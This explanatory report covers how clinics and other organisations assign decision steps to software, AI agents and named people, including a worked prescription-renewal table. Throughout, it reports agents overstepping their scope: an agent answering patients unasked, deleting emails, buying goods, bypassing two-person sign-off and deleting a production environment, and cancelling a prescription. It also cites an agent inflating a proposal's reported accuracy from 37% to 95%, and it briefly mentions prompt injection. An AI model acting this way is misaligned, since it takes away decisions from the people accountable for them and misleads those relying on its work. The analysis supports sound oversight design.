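# Dividing decisions among software, AI agents and people, and keeping agents out of decisions meant for people

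## What do software, agent and human each do in a decision workflow?

Hospitals, insurers, public offices and software companies now often divide the work behind a decision among conventional software, an AI agent and a person. The software applies written rules. The agent, a program built around a language model, reads documents, drafts text and operates other programs. The person makes, or should make, what are usually called consequential decisions, meaning choices that materially affect someone's health, money, job or rights, or that are hard to undo. Role allocation is the written assignment of each step to one of the three. Much of the difficulty comes from steps that pass from the person to the agent without anyone writing that down.

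Suppose a clinic has an agent summarise the messages that patients send overnight, so that a nurse can sort them at eight. One patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The agent lists her question in the summary, as it should, but also writes back telling her to avoid ibuprofen. The advice is sound, and the nurse would probably have said the same. But nobody at the clinic gave the agent the job of answering patients. It could reply only because the account it used to read messages could also send them.

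*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An office worker asks her agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete, and the agent deletes several itself. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, but Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent has still broken the terms of the arrangement, because the most basic duty of anyone who acts for someone else is to stay within the assigned scope, whether or not harm follows.

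### Rules, model-chosen steps and judgement

Software here means the part of a workflow that follows fixed, written rules and gives the same output for the same input. A laboratory system that flags every potassium result above a set threshold is software. So is early clinical decision support, which *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes as deterministic IF-THEN logic. If a flag is wrong, either the rule or the data are at fault, and someone can read the rule to check.

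An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and can act through tools, such as reading a record or drafting an order. Dinc and Ardic give the example of an agent told to optimise one patient's anticoagulation (treatment with drugs that keep her blood from clotting). It might retrieve guidelines, assess her bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring programme. No programmer has to fix the order of these steps in advance, and it might change from one run to the next. Mittal, Neville and colleagues point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) that the user delegates both the task and considerable discretion over how to do it, since a short request in ordinary language cannot spell out every step.

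The named human is the person recorded as having made a given decision, in medicine usually a licensed clinician. She contributes judgement, and others can later ask her what she looked at, what she ruled out and why. An agent can also generate reasons on request, but these are further output from the same model, and a licensing board cannot summon the agent to answer for the decision.

A single decision can draw on all of them. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) presents a system for following clinical guidelines in which a language model reads the patient's record and extracts the facts needed to check the guideline's conditions. Plain software, called a rule executor, then makes the decisions that the guideline defines. The model writes the final answer, but only within the options the executor has left open. The boundary between the model and the executor matters a good deal,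 because if the model passed along free text and its own guess at the disease stage, its mistakes would still affect the decision and the rules would make them look rigorous.

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), the agent can choose only from a predefined set of options. The system records the evidence available at each stage and the probability the agent assigned to each option. A clinician can then use this record to decide whether to approve, modify or reject the proposed order.

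### Task, authority, accountability and liability

Statements such as "the AI decided" or "the doctor is responsible" conflate several things that can belong to different parties. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies on AI in nursing, distinguishes three of them. Task execution is what a system does. Decision authority is the right to determine, approve, interrupt or enact a course of care. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, which someone can have without having caused the outcome. In a hospital, this duty includes investigating a failure, telling the people it affected and arranging a remedy.

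Legal liability is a fourth thing, and means exposure to an order from a court or regulator, such as an order to pay damages. Professional codes do not determine who is liable. El Arab and colleagues note that the guidance they rely on for accountability, from the International Council of Nurses and the World Health Organization, is ethical and professional and does not establish who is liable in law.

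Decision authority, task performance, accountability and liability can fall to four different parties. Suppose a physician, who holds the decision authority, lowers a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin. An agent performs the task of sending the new dose to the patient and the pharmacy, and gets the tablet strength wrong. Hospital policy makes the medical director accountable because he approved the workflow, so he has to explain the error to the patient and make sure someone investigates it. When the patient sues, the court finds the hospital liable as a corporation, and the hospital pays. A doctor who works alone, writes her own prescriptions and carries her own insurance holds all four, which is probably why people rarely need to distinguish them in everyday speech.

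In the inbox case, the agent performed a task and in effect made a decision that belonged to the nurse. Doing so did not give it the authority to make that decision. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction between ability and authority in their environment for testing agents, where an agent can delete workspace files but is not permitted to. The clinic is still accountable for the reply and has to explain it to the patient, although nobody there knew about it when it was sent.

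People who write about this worry most about that last combination, answering for something one could not control. El Arab and colleagues hold that anyone who is accountable should also have the authority and practical capacity to control the risk. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* ties accountability to what each party can know and control, and cites an American Medical Association proposal to share responsibility among the developers, the hospital and the clinician. But US malpractice law currently holds physicians responsible both for following a harmful AI recommendation and for ignoring a helpful one, according to *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* by Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026).

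### Scope, and how it creeps

An agent's scope is the data, tools, goals and time span within which it has permission to work. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that "scope" may refer to an action (deleting a document), a resource (medical data) or both (editing a budget report), and that resources are easier to restrict than actions. The clinic chose the easier option and gave the agent access to a resource, the inbox, when it meant only to let the agent read it.

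In conventional software, access rules either allow or forbid each action for a given role. An agent gets much of its authority from natural-language instructions, which leave gaps. For example, the instruction "Summarise the messages" omits "and do not answer them", because nobody would think to say that to a human assistant.

Zhang and colleagues make the boundary testable with an "authorization contract", written A = (I, C, O). I is the instruction, C is a set of completion criteria, and O is a set of out-of-authorization actions. They check each run of the agent against C and O separately. A run completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in C, and it is out of authorization if it performs at least one action in O. For the clinic, I is the request for a summary, C might contain "the summary covers every unread message", and O would contain "sends a message to a patient".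 The agent's morning run satisfies C but also performs an action in O, so a check on task completion alone would pass it. Someone has to list the actions in O, so the check will miss any overreach that nobody anticipated.

Scope creep is the gradual or unapproved widening of what an agent does or decides. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents and distinguished scope creep within a single task from scope creep that builds up across many. They call the first a "boundary violation". For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. They call the second an "overextension of delegated authority", in which a permission granted for one purpose carries over into others. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's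 elevated access while fixing a bug, which let it bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need. It deleted and recreated the environment, and an Amazon cloud service in mainland China went down for roughly 13 hours. Wang and colleagues assigned 261 incidents to the first category and 44 to the second, but they warn that such counts reflect what people report, and slow widening is presumably harder to notice and so to report.

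Other researchers categorise these behaviours differently. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, call an agent "overeager" when it does more than a harmless request asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) classes the same behaviour as "scope-creep", though it need not be gradual. Mittal and colleagues, working from users' complaints on Reddit, have separate categories for acting on work outside the task, leaving an assigned role (an adviser that starts making the changes itself) and taking a consequential step without asking. The clinic's agent arguably did all of these in one reply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "authority drift" to describe a change in permissions rather than behaviour, in which what an agent can effectively do at some tool becomes broader, less attributable or less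 time-bound than the authority it had when the task began. This drift can exist for months before an agent makes any use of it.

### What scope creep is not

Suppose the clinic's agent had sent no reply but had left the blood thinner out of its summary. This could hurt the patient more than the reply did, but it would still be an ordinary error inside the role, because summarising was the agent's job. Mittal and colleagues left pure capability failures out of their taxonomy for this reason, and Qu and colleagues likewise treat overeager action as a problem of authorization, separate from capability. A more accurate model would fix the summary, but it could still answer patients unasked.

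An agent can also go outside its scope because it gets a fact wrong. The AI company Anthropic, writing about its coding agent, lists "honest mistakes" in which the agent takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch of the code for its own. Anthropic classifies by cause, so it separates these mistakes from overeager behaviour. Under the contract test of Zhang and colleagues, the same mistakes would count as out of authorization whenever the action is in O, because that test checks only whether the action occurred.

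Sorting by cause matters most when an outsider is involved. A message to the clinic might contain text written to steer the agent, for example by telling it to confirm a refill. This is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in a file, web page or tool output redirect the agent toward an attacker's purpose. The resulting message to the patient could be identical to one an overeager agent would have sent without an attack. Two of the 14 types of pressure in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are such attacks, while the other 12 are ordinary features of work with no adversary. A clinic that blamed every unrequested reply on hacking would look for an intruder even when there was none, as in the ibuprofen case.

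An agent's role can also widen properly, without scope creep. For example, the clinic's medical lead might review a month of the agent's drafts, record in writing that it may answer questions about opening hours, and set a date to revisit the decision. El Arab and colleagues say that organisations should specify before implementation who can modify task boundaries and who can suspend the system. A harder case is a clinic where staff notice the agent's replies, find them helpful and let them continue for half a year. By the definition above, the role has still crept, because nobody with the authority to move the boundary did so.

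### What counts as an agent in health care

Dividing decisions this way assumes that people can tell an agent from other programs, but people in health care disagree about what an agent is. Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, install or use medical AI. Developers tended to define agents by their ability to plan, remember, use tools and break down problems. Clinicians and the people who install the systems meant something more modest, which one interviewee described as "automating a workflow with concrete steps". A professor of medicine called the term "kind of a buzzword", and another participant would not apply it to most current products because they do one task and stop. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each view is, but they do show that the same system can be "agentic" or not depending on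 whom one asks. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that this disagreement helps each group place responsibility elsewhere, with developers describing the system as a mere tool and hospitals pointing to the vendor's claims of autonomy.

Some definitions of "agent" include human control. Dinc and Ardic use the word for workflow support that has limited autonomy and requires explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) places agents at level 3 of its scale, where they may plan and call tools but can only draft and queue messages or orders until a clinician signs off. These are sensible rules for building a product, but they have an odd consequence as definitions. Once the clinic's program had sent its reply without sign-off, it would no longer fit the description of a level 3 agent, just when someone most needs a word for it.

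El Arab and colleagues avoid this by looking only at what a system reportedly does. They put three tests to each study in their review:

1. The system carries out a goal-directed sequence of more than one meaningful action.
2. Information that arises during the run changes what happens next, such as the next task, route, tool or query. A change in the wording of a final answer does not count.
3. Depending on what happens during the run, the system uses an outside tool or information source, changes something in its environment, or hands the case over. Conversation alone fails this test, and so does a lookup or handover that takes place in every case.

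An emergency-triage system passed because, when it detected a threat, it stopped the interview and routed the simulated case to a clinician. A system for predicting delirium failed the third test because it searched every time, although the patient's state changed what it searched for. Of the 28 reports in the review, 13 passed all three tests.

The reviewers devised the tests themselves, and nobody has validated them. The results also depend on how a study describes its system. A write-up of the clinic's summariser would say that it opens the inbox, summarises every message and displays the result, and a system described that way fails the second and third tests. But on the morning of the ibuprofen question, the same program took a step that no write-up would have included, and that step made it pass the second test and arguably the third.

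Fixed rules can also satisfy the second test. A hospital alarm that pages the on-call doctor when a potassium result is too high, and otherwise files the result, seems to meet all three tests without a language model. El Arab and colleagues accept this and say their framework does not establish that a language model controls the actions. The stricter definition, on which a language model must choose the next step, is more useful for dividing up decisions because it separates agents from systems like the alarm, whose rule a hospital can read before it runs to know whom it will page.

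## How is each step assigned to software, an agent or a person?

Engineers divided work between people and machines long before language models existed, and they called the task function allocation. Their methods assume two parties, an operator and a machine, whereas a clinic that uses an agent divides work among software, the agent and people. These methods are still the place to start, because the newer proposals for agents borrow heavily from them.

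### Comparing what people and machines do well

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. He and his nine co-authors wanted a general answer to how people and machines should share responsibility, and they offered a list of 11 statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. People surpassed the machines of the day in six respects:

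- detecting faint sights and sounds
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from cases to a general conclusion
- exercising judgement

Machines surpassed people in five:

- responding quickly and applying force smoothly
- doing repetitive, routine work
- storing information briefly and then erasing it
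- reasoning deductively, which includes calculation
- doing many things at once

Taken literally, the list means that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator. In a clinic, software would calculate the dose and the nurse would deal with the message that sounds odd, and that division is still sensible. But an agent can do several things the list assigns to people: recall a great deal, find patterns in text and change its procedure as it goes. Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

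In 1962 Fitts himself called his effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", but a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that his list, or some variant of it, was still the most widely used technique. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that describes how people have actually automated things, though they accept that some of its 11 statements may no longer hold.

Critics have complained that the list ignores tasks that both parties do equally well, or that neither does well. A worse gap for consequential decisions is that it compares ability and leaves out authority. If an agent came to judge prescription renewals better than the average doctor, following the list would mean giving it the renewals without settling who explains a bad renewal to the patient.

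In 1987, Reason objected to the list by observing that if someone could describe a task exactly, a machine should perform it, and if not, only the ill-defined flexibility of a human being would do. For decades those were the only two options. The objection is more useful now that an agent can take on work nobody can describe exactly, such as working out what a patient means by "funny turns". The division therefore needs a third party, but the agent's work is harder to check because there is no exact description to compare it with.

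### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, so "should we automate renewals?" is too broad a question.

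In a clinic that manages warfarin, software could automatically fetch every new clotting result and calculate how far it is from the target range. At the third stage, choosing a dose, the software might only show the doctor a few possible changes. Once she picks one, software could automatically send it to the pharmacy. The clinic would have automated the choice of dose hardly at all and the other three stages almost completely, so a single label such as "semi-automated" would describe it poorly.

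Parasuraman and colleagues choose levels of automation by looking first at how each would affect the person still involved. Their main criteria are that person's mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Most buyers, by contrast, would presumably ask first whether the product works.

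The split also shows that an agent can influence a decision well before the decision stage. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), who study supply chains, count interpreting and ranking information as a form of delegated authority. An agent that sorts 40 overnight messages by urgency affects who waits until the afternoon, even though it doesn't treat anyone.

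Trumpler and colleagues also offer some evidence that the right level of autonomy depends on a step's position in the process. They scored the autonomy of agents playing the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which companies along a supply chain order stock from one another. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. But companies upstream, towards the producer, did better with more autonomous agents, while those downstream, towards the customer, did worse. The game is very different from a clinic, so this result supports setting levels step by step but doesn't support any particular level.

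Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another human-factors researcher that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ from what happens in real ones. It is therefore safer to use the four stages as a checklist for finding assignments that nobody has made explicitly than to use them to predict how the nurse will behave afterwards.

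### Automating a step changes the work that remains

Dekker and Woods went further in 2002 and rejected function allocation altogether. De Winter and Dodou report that the pair were criticising the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a step and leave everything else unchanged. Dekker and Woods denied that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, arguing that a machine that makes up for one human weakness creates new strengths and weaknesses in the people around it, often ones that nobody anticipated. They advised developers to stop asking who does what and ask how automated systems could become good "team players".

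If a nurse who used to write replies to patients now reviews an agent's drafts, her work has changed, even though a role table could still say "nurse answers patients." She used to read each message closely because she could not have answered it otherwise. Now she can approve a reply after reading only the draft. Her new work is to compare a fluent draft with the patient's message and notice what the draft leaves out, which is a different skill and probably a duller one.

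De Winter and Dodou reply that the Fitts report itself contained many of these warnings. It urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown, predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their manual skill, and recommended that human tasks be active ones. De Winter and Dodou also argue that talk of teamwork does not help an engineer decide whether to automate a given function. Parasuraman and colleagues, who proposed the most influential model of allocation, had accepted much of the objection two years before Dekker and Woods made it, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

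Dekker and Woods seem right about the consequences and wrong about the remedy, at least for medicine. A clinic cannot stop asking who does what, because a patient or a regulator may ask the same question. The lists still provide a first draft, in which routine and deductive steps go to fixed software and judgement stays with a person. The designer then has to review the person's steps and ask what the person will see, how long they will have, and whether they will still do enough of the work to notice when something is wrong. If the answers are poor, the person needs a different step, even if the machine does the old one well.

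### Recommending, authorizing and carrying out

A decision can be divided into recommending an action, authorizing it and carrying it out. A doctor writing a prescription does all three within a minute when she chooses a drug, signs for it and hands over the paper, and she has no reason to tell them apart. Once an agent is involved, each step can be assigned to a different party.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, attach authority in scientific research to particular acts: proposing, recommending, executing, approving, redirecting, stopping, reassigning and escalating. For every activity, a designer writes down who performs it, which consequential decisions go with it, and who may make each of them. Role names don't specify this authority, since an agent called the "critic" may find a fault in an experiment but have no right to halt it.

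The name "renewal assistant" also leaves open whether an agent may refuse a request, put one on hold or cancel an order that a doctor has already signed. Stopping a request or order deserves its own entry because designers may treat it as the safe option. Holding an insulin order over a weekend could be dangerous, even though the same delay does little harm for a cholesterol drug.

Trumpler and colleagues also separate authority from autonomy, which is how independently an agent makes its decisions in practice. An agent that sends appointment reminders all night unsupervised has little authority but a lot of autonomy. An agent that proposes cancer treatments to a panel of doctors, who discuss every proposal, has little of either, although its subject is far more serious. People who worry about "autonomous AI in medicine" may be worried about authority or autonomy, and reducing one does not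 reduce the other.

The usual compromise for clinical agents is to let the agent draft an order and queue it for a clinician to sign. This is level 3 on the scale in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, where the agent recommends an action and does most of the work to carry it out, but a clinician must authorize it. At level 0, a model answers questions such as "What is MRI?" At level 1, it might extract a medication list from a discharge note. At level 2, it might say whether an MRI would be appropriate for a particular patient, but it takes no action.

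Drafting and queueing are attractive because a draft has no effect on the patient and anyone can delete it. But according to the survey, risks accumulate from one level to the next. A level 3 agent can invent facts, misattribute them and reason inconsistently, as lower-level models do, and it can also misuse its tools. A queued order may therefore be wrong in more ways than a summary, even though it looks more finished.

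There is little reason to have a language model choose anything after a physician signs an order. In the warfarin case described earlier, the physician set the right dose, but the agent sent the wrong tablet strength. Fixed software that transmits exactly what the physician signed would have prevented this.

Authorization can also weaken even if the same person still signs. Zheng and colleagues point out that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives the decision-maker sees can shape the decision without having the right to approve it. They count human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. If every prescription renewal arrives in the queue already completed and one click from the pharmacy, refusing one takes more work than approving it.

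Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* that clinicians must be able to review an agent's output and keep final authority. They surveyed 223 studies and found that research remains concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings, so little is known about how this principle works on a busy ward.

### What has to go with the task

Delegating a job involves more than splitting it into steps. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a sequence of decisions about who gets which task. In this account, delegation also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, and includes clear roles and boundaries, clear intent, and a way for the parties to establish trust.

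An agent that helps with renewals might have the authority to prepare orders but never to sign them, and its boundary might be blood-pressure drugs at an unchanged dose. Intent is easy to leave out. If the clinic tells the agent only to clear the queue, the agent could prepare a renewal for everyone, but the clinic wants patients to continue treatment that is still right for them. Trust could rest on a record of how often the doctor has had to correct the agent's drafts.

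In the framework, people and AI agents can both delegate steps and receive them, but only people can take on accountability. A pharmacist, for example, can become accountable for a step that a physician delegates. The steps an agent performs still need a named person who is accountable for them.

Tomašev and colleagues also list 11 characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it, four of which bear directly on medicine. Criticality is how bad a failure would be. Verifiability is how hard it is to check the result, which takes few resources for a mathematical proof and many for open-ended research. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, and they contrast drafting an email with sending one. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, and when it does, a person has to supply the values.

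Tomašev and colleagues also borrow concepts from human organisations. One is the span of control, the number of workers a manager can supervise well, which becomes the number of agents an expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. Another is the authority gradient, an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so steep that junior people keep quiet about problems. Agents may also fail to raise problems, because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query. In a clinic, a written escalation condition at least instructs the agent to stop, so less depends on whether it would object.

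They also argue that rigorously monitoring an agent on a high-consequence task can cost so much that it is cheaper to have a person do the task.

### What people want to hand over

All of this leaves out the people the decisions affect. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented character, Maya, who happily lets an agent rebook a flight and answer her landlord, but hesitates when it offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication schedule based on the previous night's readings.

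To find out whether people draw such lines, they surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026, all of whom had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, scored from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

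Travel had the highest mean rating, 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. Medicine and physical health averaged 1.95, and mental health and emotional support had the lowest mean, 1.51. People wanted complete automation in 25.3% of the communication ratings but only 10.4% of the medical ones, and 31.8% of the mental health ratings were "none". The medical mean is almost exactly "a moderate amount", so on average these respondents wanted AI to have some role in their medical care without taking over.

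Survey respondents trusted a human worker (3.41 on a five-point scale) and a team of human and AI (3.43) about equally, and an AI agent alone less (3.02). Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. With other factors held constant, people who trusted the agent one point more wanted about 0.47 points more automation. Concern about privacy made no detectable difference once the model included the other factors. Nor did the amount of collaboration people thought a task needed, so wanting to stay involved was not simply the opposite of wanting automation. These are correlations from a single survey, and wanting to hand off a task may itself lead people to trust the agent more.

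Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps oversight or the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers support this conclusion less strongly than the phrase suggests. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, with 25.6% doing both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept review, approval or a final decision for the human. The question asked how the AI should perform the task and did not mention oversight, so leaving oversight out of an answer is weak evidence that people would give it up and no evidence that they would insist on it.

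The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI (61.9% had a positive attitude to it), and they judged imaginary agents that they never saw make a mistake. The main limitation is that the survey measures what people want, which cannot show whether a step is safe to delegate. It does show that people's preferences differ a good deal, and a clinic could allow for this by letting any patient ask for a person.

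### Five questions for assigning a step

The older methods and the newer proposals can be reduced to a handful of questions that a designer can ask about each step.

1. Can someone write the rule down? If so, and if the data arrive in a fixed form, software should apply it. Such steps are the routine and deductive tasks on Fitts's list.
2. Does the input need interpretation? Free text, scanned letters and vague descriptions of symptoms are where an agent is worth having. Its output should be something that a rule or a person can use and check, such as a quoted passage.
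3. Can the clinic undo the effect? It can delete a draft, but nobody can take back a swallowed tablet. Steps whose effects are hard to undo need approval before anything happens.
4. Does the choice depend on what the patient values? If two well-informed patients with the same test results could reasonably choose differently, the step belongs to the clinician and the patient.
5. Who will have to justify it? The clinic should name this person in advance and then check that she has the authority, the information and the time to control the outcome. If nobody is willing to be named, the step should not run at all.

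The first two questions concern who can do the work, and the others concern who should decide. Their answers can conflict. For example, a choice may follow a clear rule but be impossible to undo. The usual solution is then to split the step, so that software applies the rule and a person approves the result. Checking also takes time, and if the nurse needs as long to verify the agent's reading of a message as to read the message herself, she may as well do the whole step.

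### An example: renewing a blood-pressure prescription

Suppose a 58-year-old man who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, requests another 90-day supply through his clinic's website and adds, "Still got that tickle in my throat." Lisinopril can cause a dry cough, raise potassium and, rarely, cause dangerous swelling of the face or throat. Renewing the prescription therefore takes more than checking that the old one is about to run out.

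The clinic has a nurse called Amadi, a pharmacist called Lind and a physician, Dr Koch. In the table below, the named human answers for the step and receives its escalations. The conditions are illustrative, and a real clinic would take them from its own guidelines.

| Step | Owner | Permitted inputs | Permitted output | Escalate when | Named human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Match the request to a patient and a current prescription | Software | Request form, patient's identity, list of active prescriptions | A match or "no match" | There is no match, or a clinician has stopped the drug | Amadi |
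| 2. Pick out symptoms and changes from the message (disputed) | Agent | This message and earlier ones about the drug | A list, with the patient's own words beside each item; no reply to the patient | The message suggests swelling, fainting or pregnancy, or its meaning is unclear | Amadi |
| 3. Check readings and test results against the renewal rules | Software | Blood pressure, potassium, kidney function, medicine list | Pass or fail for each rule, with the date of the result | Any rule fails, or a result is missing or too old | Lind |
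| 4. Search letters and notes for anything the medicine list lacks | Agent | Letters and notes since the last renewal | Passages about the drug, its dose or side effects, with links | A passage conflicts with the medicine list | Lind |
| 5. Prepare the case | Agent | Outputs of steps 1 to 4 | An unsigned renewal in the doctor's queue, or a summary with no order if any step found a problem | The case needs anything but the same drug at the same dose | Dr Koch |
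| 6. Settle with the patient what to do about a problem | Person | The full record and the patient's own account | A plan, written in the record | The case needs a specialist | Dr Koch |
| 7. Approve, change or refuse the renewal (disputed) | Person | The full record and the prepared case | A signed order, or a refusal with reasons | The decision is outside her competence | Dr Koch |
| 8. Send the order and confirm it to the patient | Software | The signed order only | The order, unchanged, to the pharmacy; a standard message to the patient | The pharmacy rejects it or does not acknowledge it | Lind |

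Steps 1 and 3 go to software because someone can write down their rules and the data are already in fixed fields. An agent could probably compare a potassium result with a limit too, but Lind would then have no rule to read when an answer looked wrong. In step 4, the relevant facts are in prose, perhaps in a hospital letter that changed the dose, so an agent reads it. The agent returns passages instead of conclusions, so Lind can check them in seconds. She still cannot see a letter that the agent missed.

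An agent suits step 5, drafting and queueing, because the material differs from case to case and nothing reaches the patient at this step. The agent's account should be technically unable to sign, since the agent may not follow a written instruction not to. When there is a problem, the agent does not prepare an order, so that renewing does not become Dr Koch's easiest option. She is responsible for step 6 because it depends on the patient's values, and for step 7 because she will have to justify the prescription. Software suits step 8 because there is nothing to interpret and a mistake could reach the patient directly.

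For the man with the tickle, the software finds his prescription and confirms that all his results pass. The agent cannot tell whether "tickle" means a cough or the start of swelling, so it escalates to Amadi, who rings him and finds that he has only a dry cough. The agent also finds a record in his notes of a cough in March that a colleague put down to a cold. Dr Koch therefore receives a summary without an order, and calls him. He could keep the drug, which controls his blood pressure well, and put up with the cough, or change to a kind that rarely causes one. He sings in a choir and wants to change. Another man might have preferred the cough to the bother of a new drug. Dr Koch writes the new prescription herself, because the agent's scope covers only renewals at the same dose.

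Competent designers would disagree about step 2. Some would have Amadi read every message, since most are short and she cannot otherwise know what the agent left out. Others would replace the free text with fixed questions about cough, swelling and pregnancy, so that software could handle the step. But a form misses whatever its designers did not think to ask, and the agent can read messages at three in the morning, when a report of swelling should not wait for the nurse. With 15 requests a day, the best choice may be for Amadi to read them all and for the agent to page whoever is on call when an urgent message arrives at night. With 500 a day, few clinics could afford to have a nurse read every message.

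They would also disagree about step 7 when every check passes and the patient reports nothing new. One designer would have Dr Koch sign each renewal, because she is prescribing a drug and has to answer for it. Another would have her sign a written protocol once and let software renew every case that meets it, if the law allows. The second can point out that a late renewal also does harm, and that a doctor who approves 60 identical drafts in a row is doing the passive monitoring that the Fitts report warned about. Under the protocol, Dr Koch would still be the named human, but she would be answering for a rule and might never have seen the patient's case.

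The two choices affect each other. The protocol can make a wrong decision if it receives wrong facts, and in this table some of those facts come from an agent's reading of messages and letters. A clinic could defend either letting an agent read the messages or letting software approve routine renewals. If it did both, the agent could miss a patient's mention of a cough in step 2, and the pharmacy would fill the prescription without any person at the clinic having read the message.

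## How does an agent come to make decisions meant for a person?

In the renewal example, Dr Koch has the last word on every prescription, and the agent's account cannot sign an order. The agent can still end up making her decisions, in any of five ways:

1. It takes an extra action because the action seems helpful.
2. It fills a gap in a vague instruction with its own choice.
3. Its ranking, default or pre-filled order becomes the decision because nobody reopens the question.
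4. It leaves something out of a summary, or doesn't escalate a case.
5. The clinic thins out the review by adding permissions, batching approvals or cutting reviewers.

An agent that pre-fills an order or leaves a fact out of a summary may be following the clinic's instructions exactly. If so, the clinic won't find a violation when it searches its logs.

### Extra actions that seem helpful

Suppose the agent is preparing the man's renewal for 20 mg lisinopril tablets and finds a second prescription, for 10 mg tablets. It looks like a leftover from before his dose went up, so the agent cancels it. But the man takes both tablets, so the cancellation cuts his dose from 30 mg to 20 mg. The clinic had blocked the agent from signing orders, but nobody had thought about whether it could cancel them.

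*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, describes a milder case. An agent permitted only to route inbox messages infers that a test result needs follow-up and drafts a message to the patient that no clinician requested. The guide calls a clinician's discovery of such an action an "automation surprise" and counts it as a safety event even if the action was correct, because a clinician who doesn't know what an agent may do cannot oversee it.

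*OverAct* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, calls this behaviour "proactive over-authorization" and measures it by comparing the tools an agent used with the fewest the request needed. It distinguishes what the user's words permit from what the user would have wanted, since people are often glad of extra help. Lind, the pharmacist, might welcome nine out of ten tidied medicine lists, and that would make her less likely to object before the tenth.

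It also matters whether the agent could have done the job without the extra step. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) distinguishes requested work, necessary side effects and expansions of the task. Saving a draft in the man's record is a necessary side effect of preparing one, whereas cancelling another prescription is an expansion. The audit also checks whether the agent told the user what it had done. Telling the user and explaining how to undo the change counts in the agent's favour only if the action is reversible.

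Extra actions are the easiest of the five to catch because they usually leave a log entry. If Lind received a list of everything the agent had changed, she could spot the cancellation the same day. Without one, the man would probably find out first, some weeks later, when the pharmacy told him he had no prescription for the smaller tablets. The agents tested by Zhang and colleagues exceeded their authorization in about one task in five. If clinical agents behave similarly, such lists would often include unauthorized actions.

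### Gaps in the instruction

Suppose the clinic tells the agent to "prepare the usual renewal". The man has asked for 90 days of tablets, but nobody has said how many refills to allow. The agent enters three, the most common number in the clinic's records, which gives him a year's supply. By filling in a field that looks like paperwork, the agent has in effect chosen when a clinician will next review his treatment.

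Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that people often state the outcome they want much more explicitly than they state who may decide what along the way. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gives two examples from tests of agents that operate a computer. One agent, running on GPT-4.1, had to share some notes with a person the user knew only slightly. The instruction didn't specify the level of access, and the agent kept the default, "Full Access". Another, running on GPT-5, had to make sure that a proposal was accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and raised the reported accuracy from 37% to 95%, when it could have polished the grammar instead. Both models date from 2025, so the examples show how this can happen but are weak evidence of how often current agents do it.

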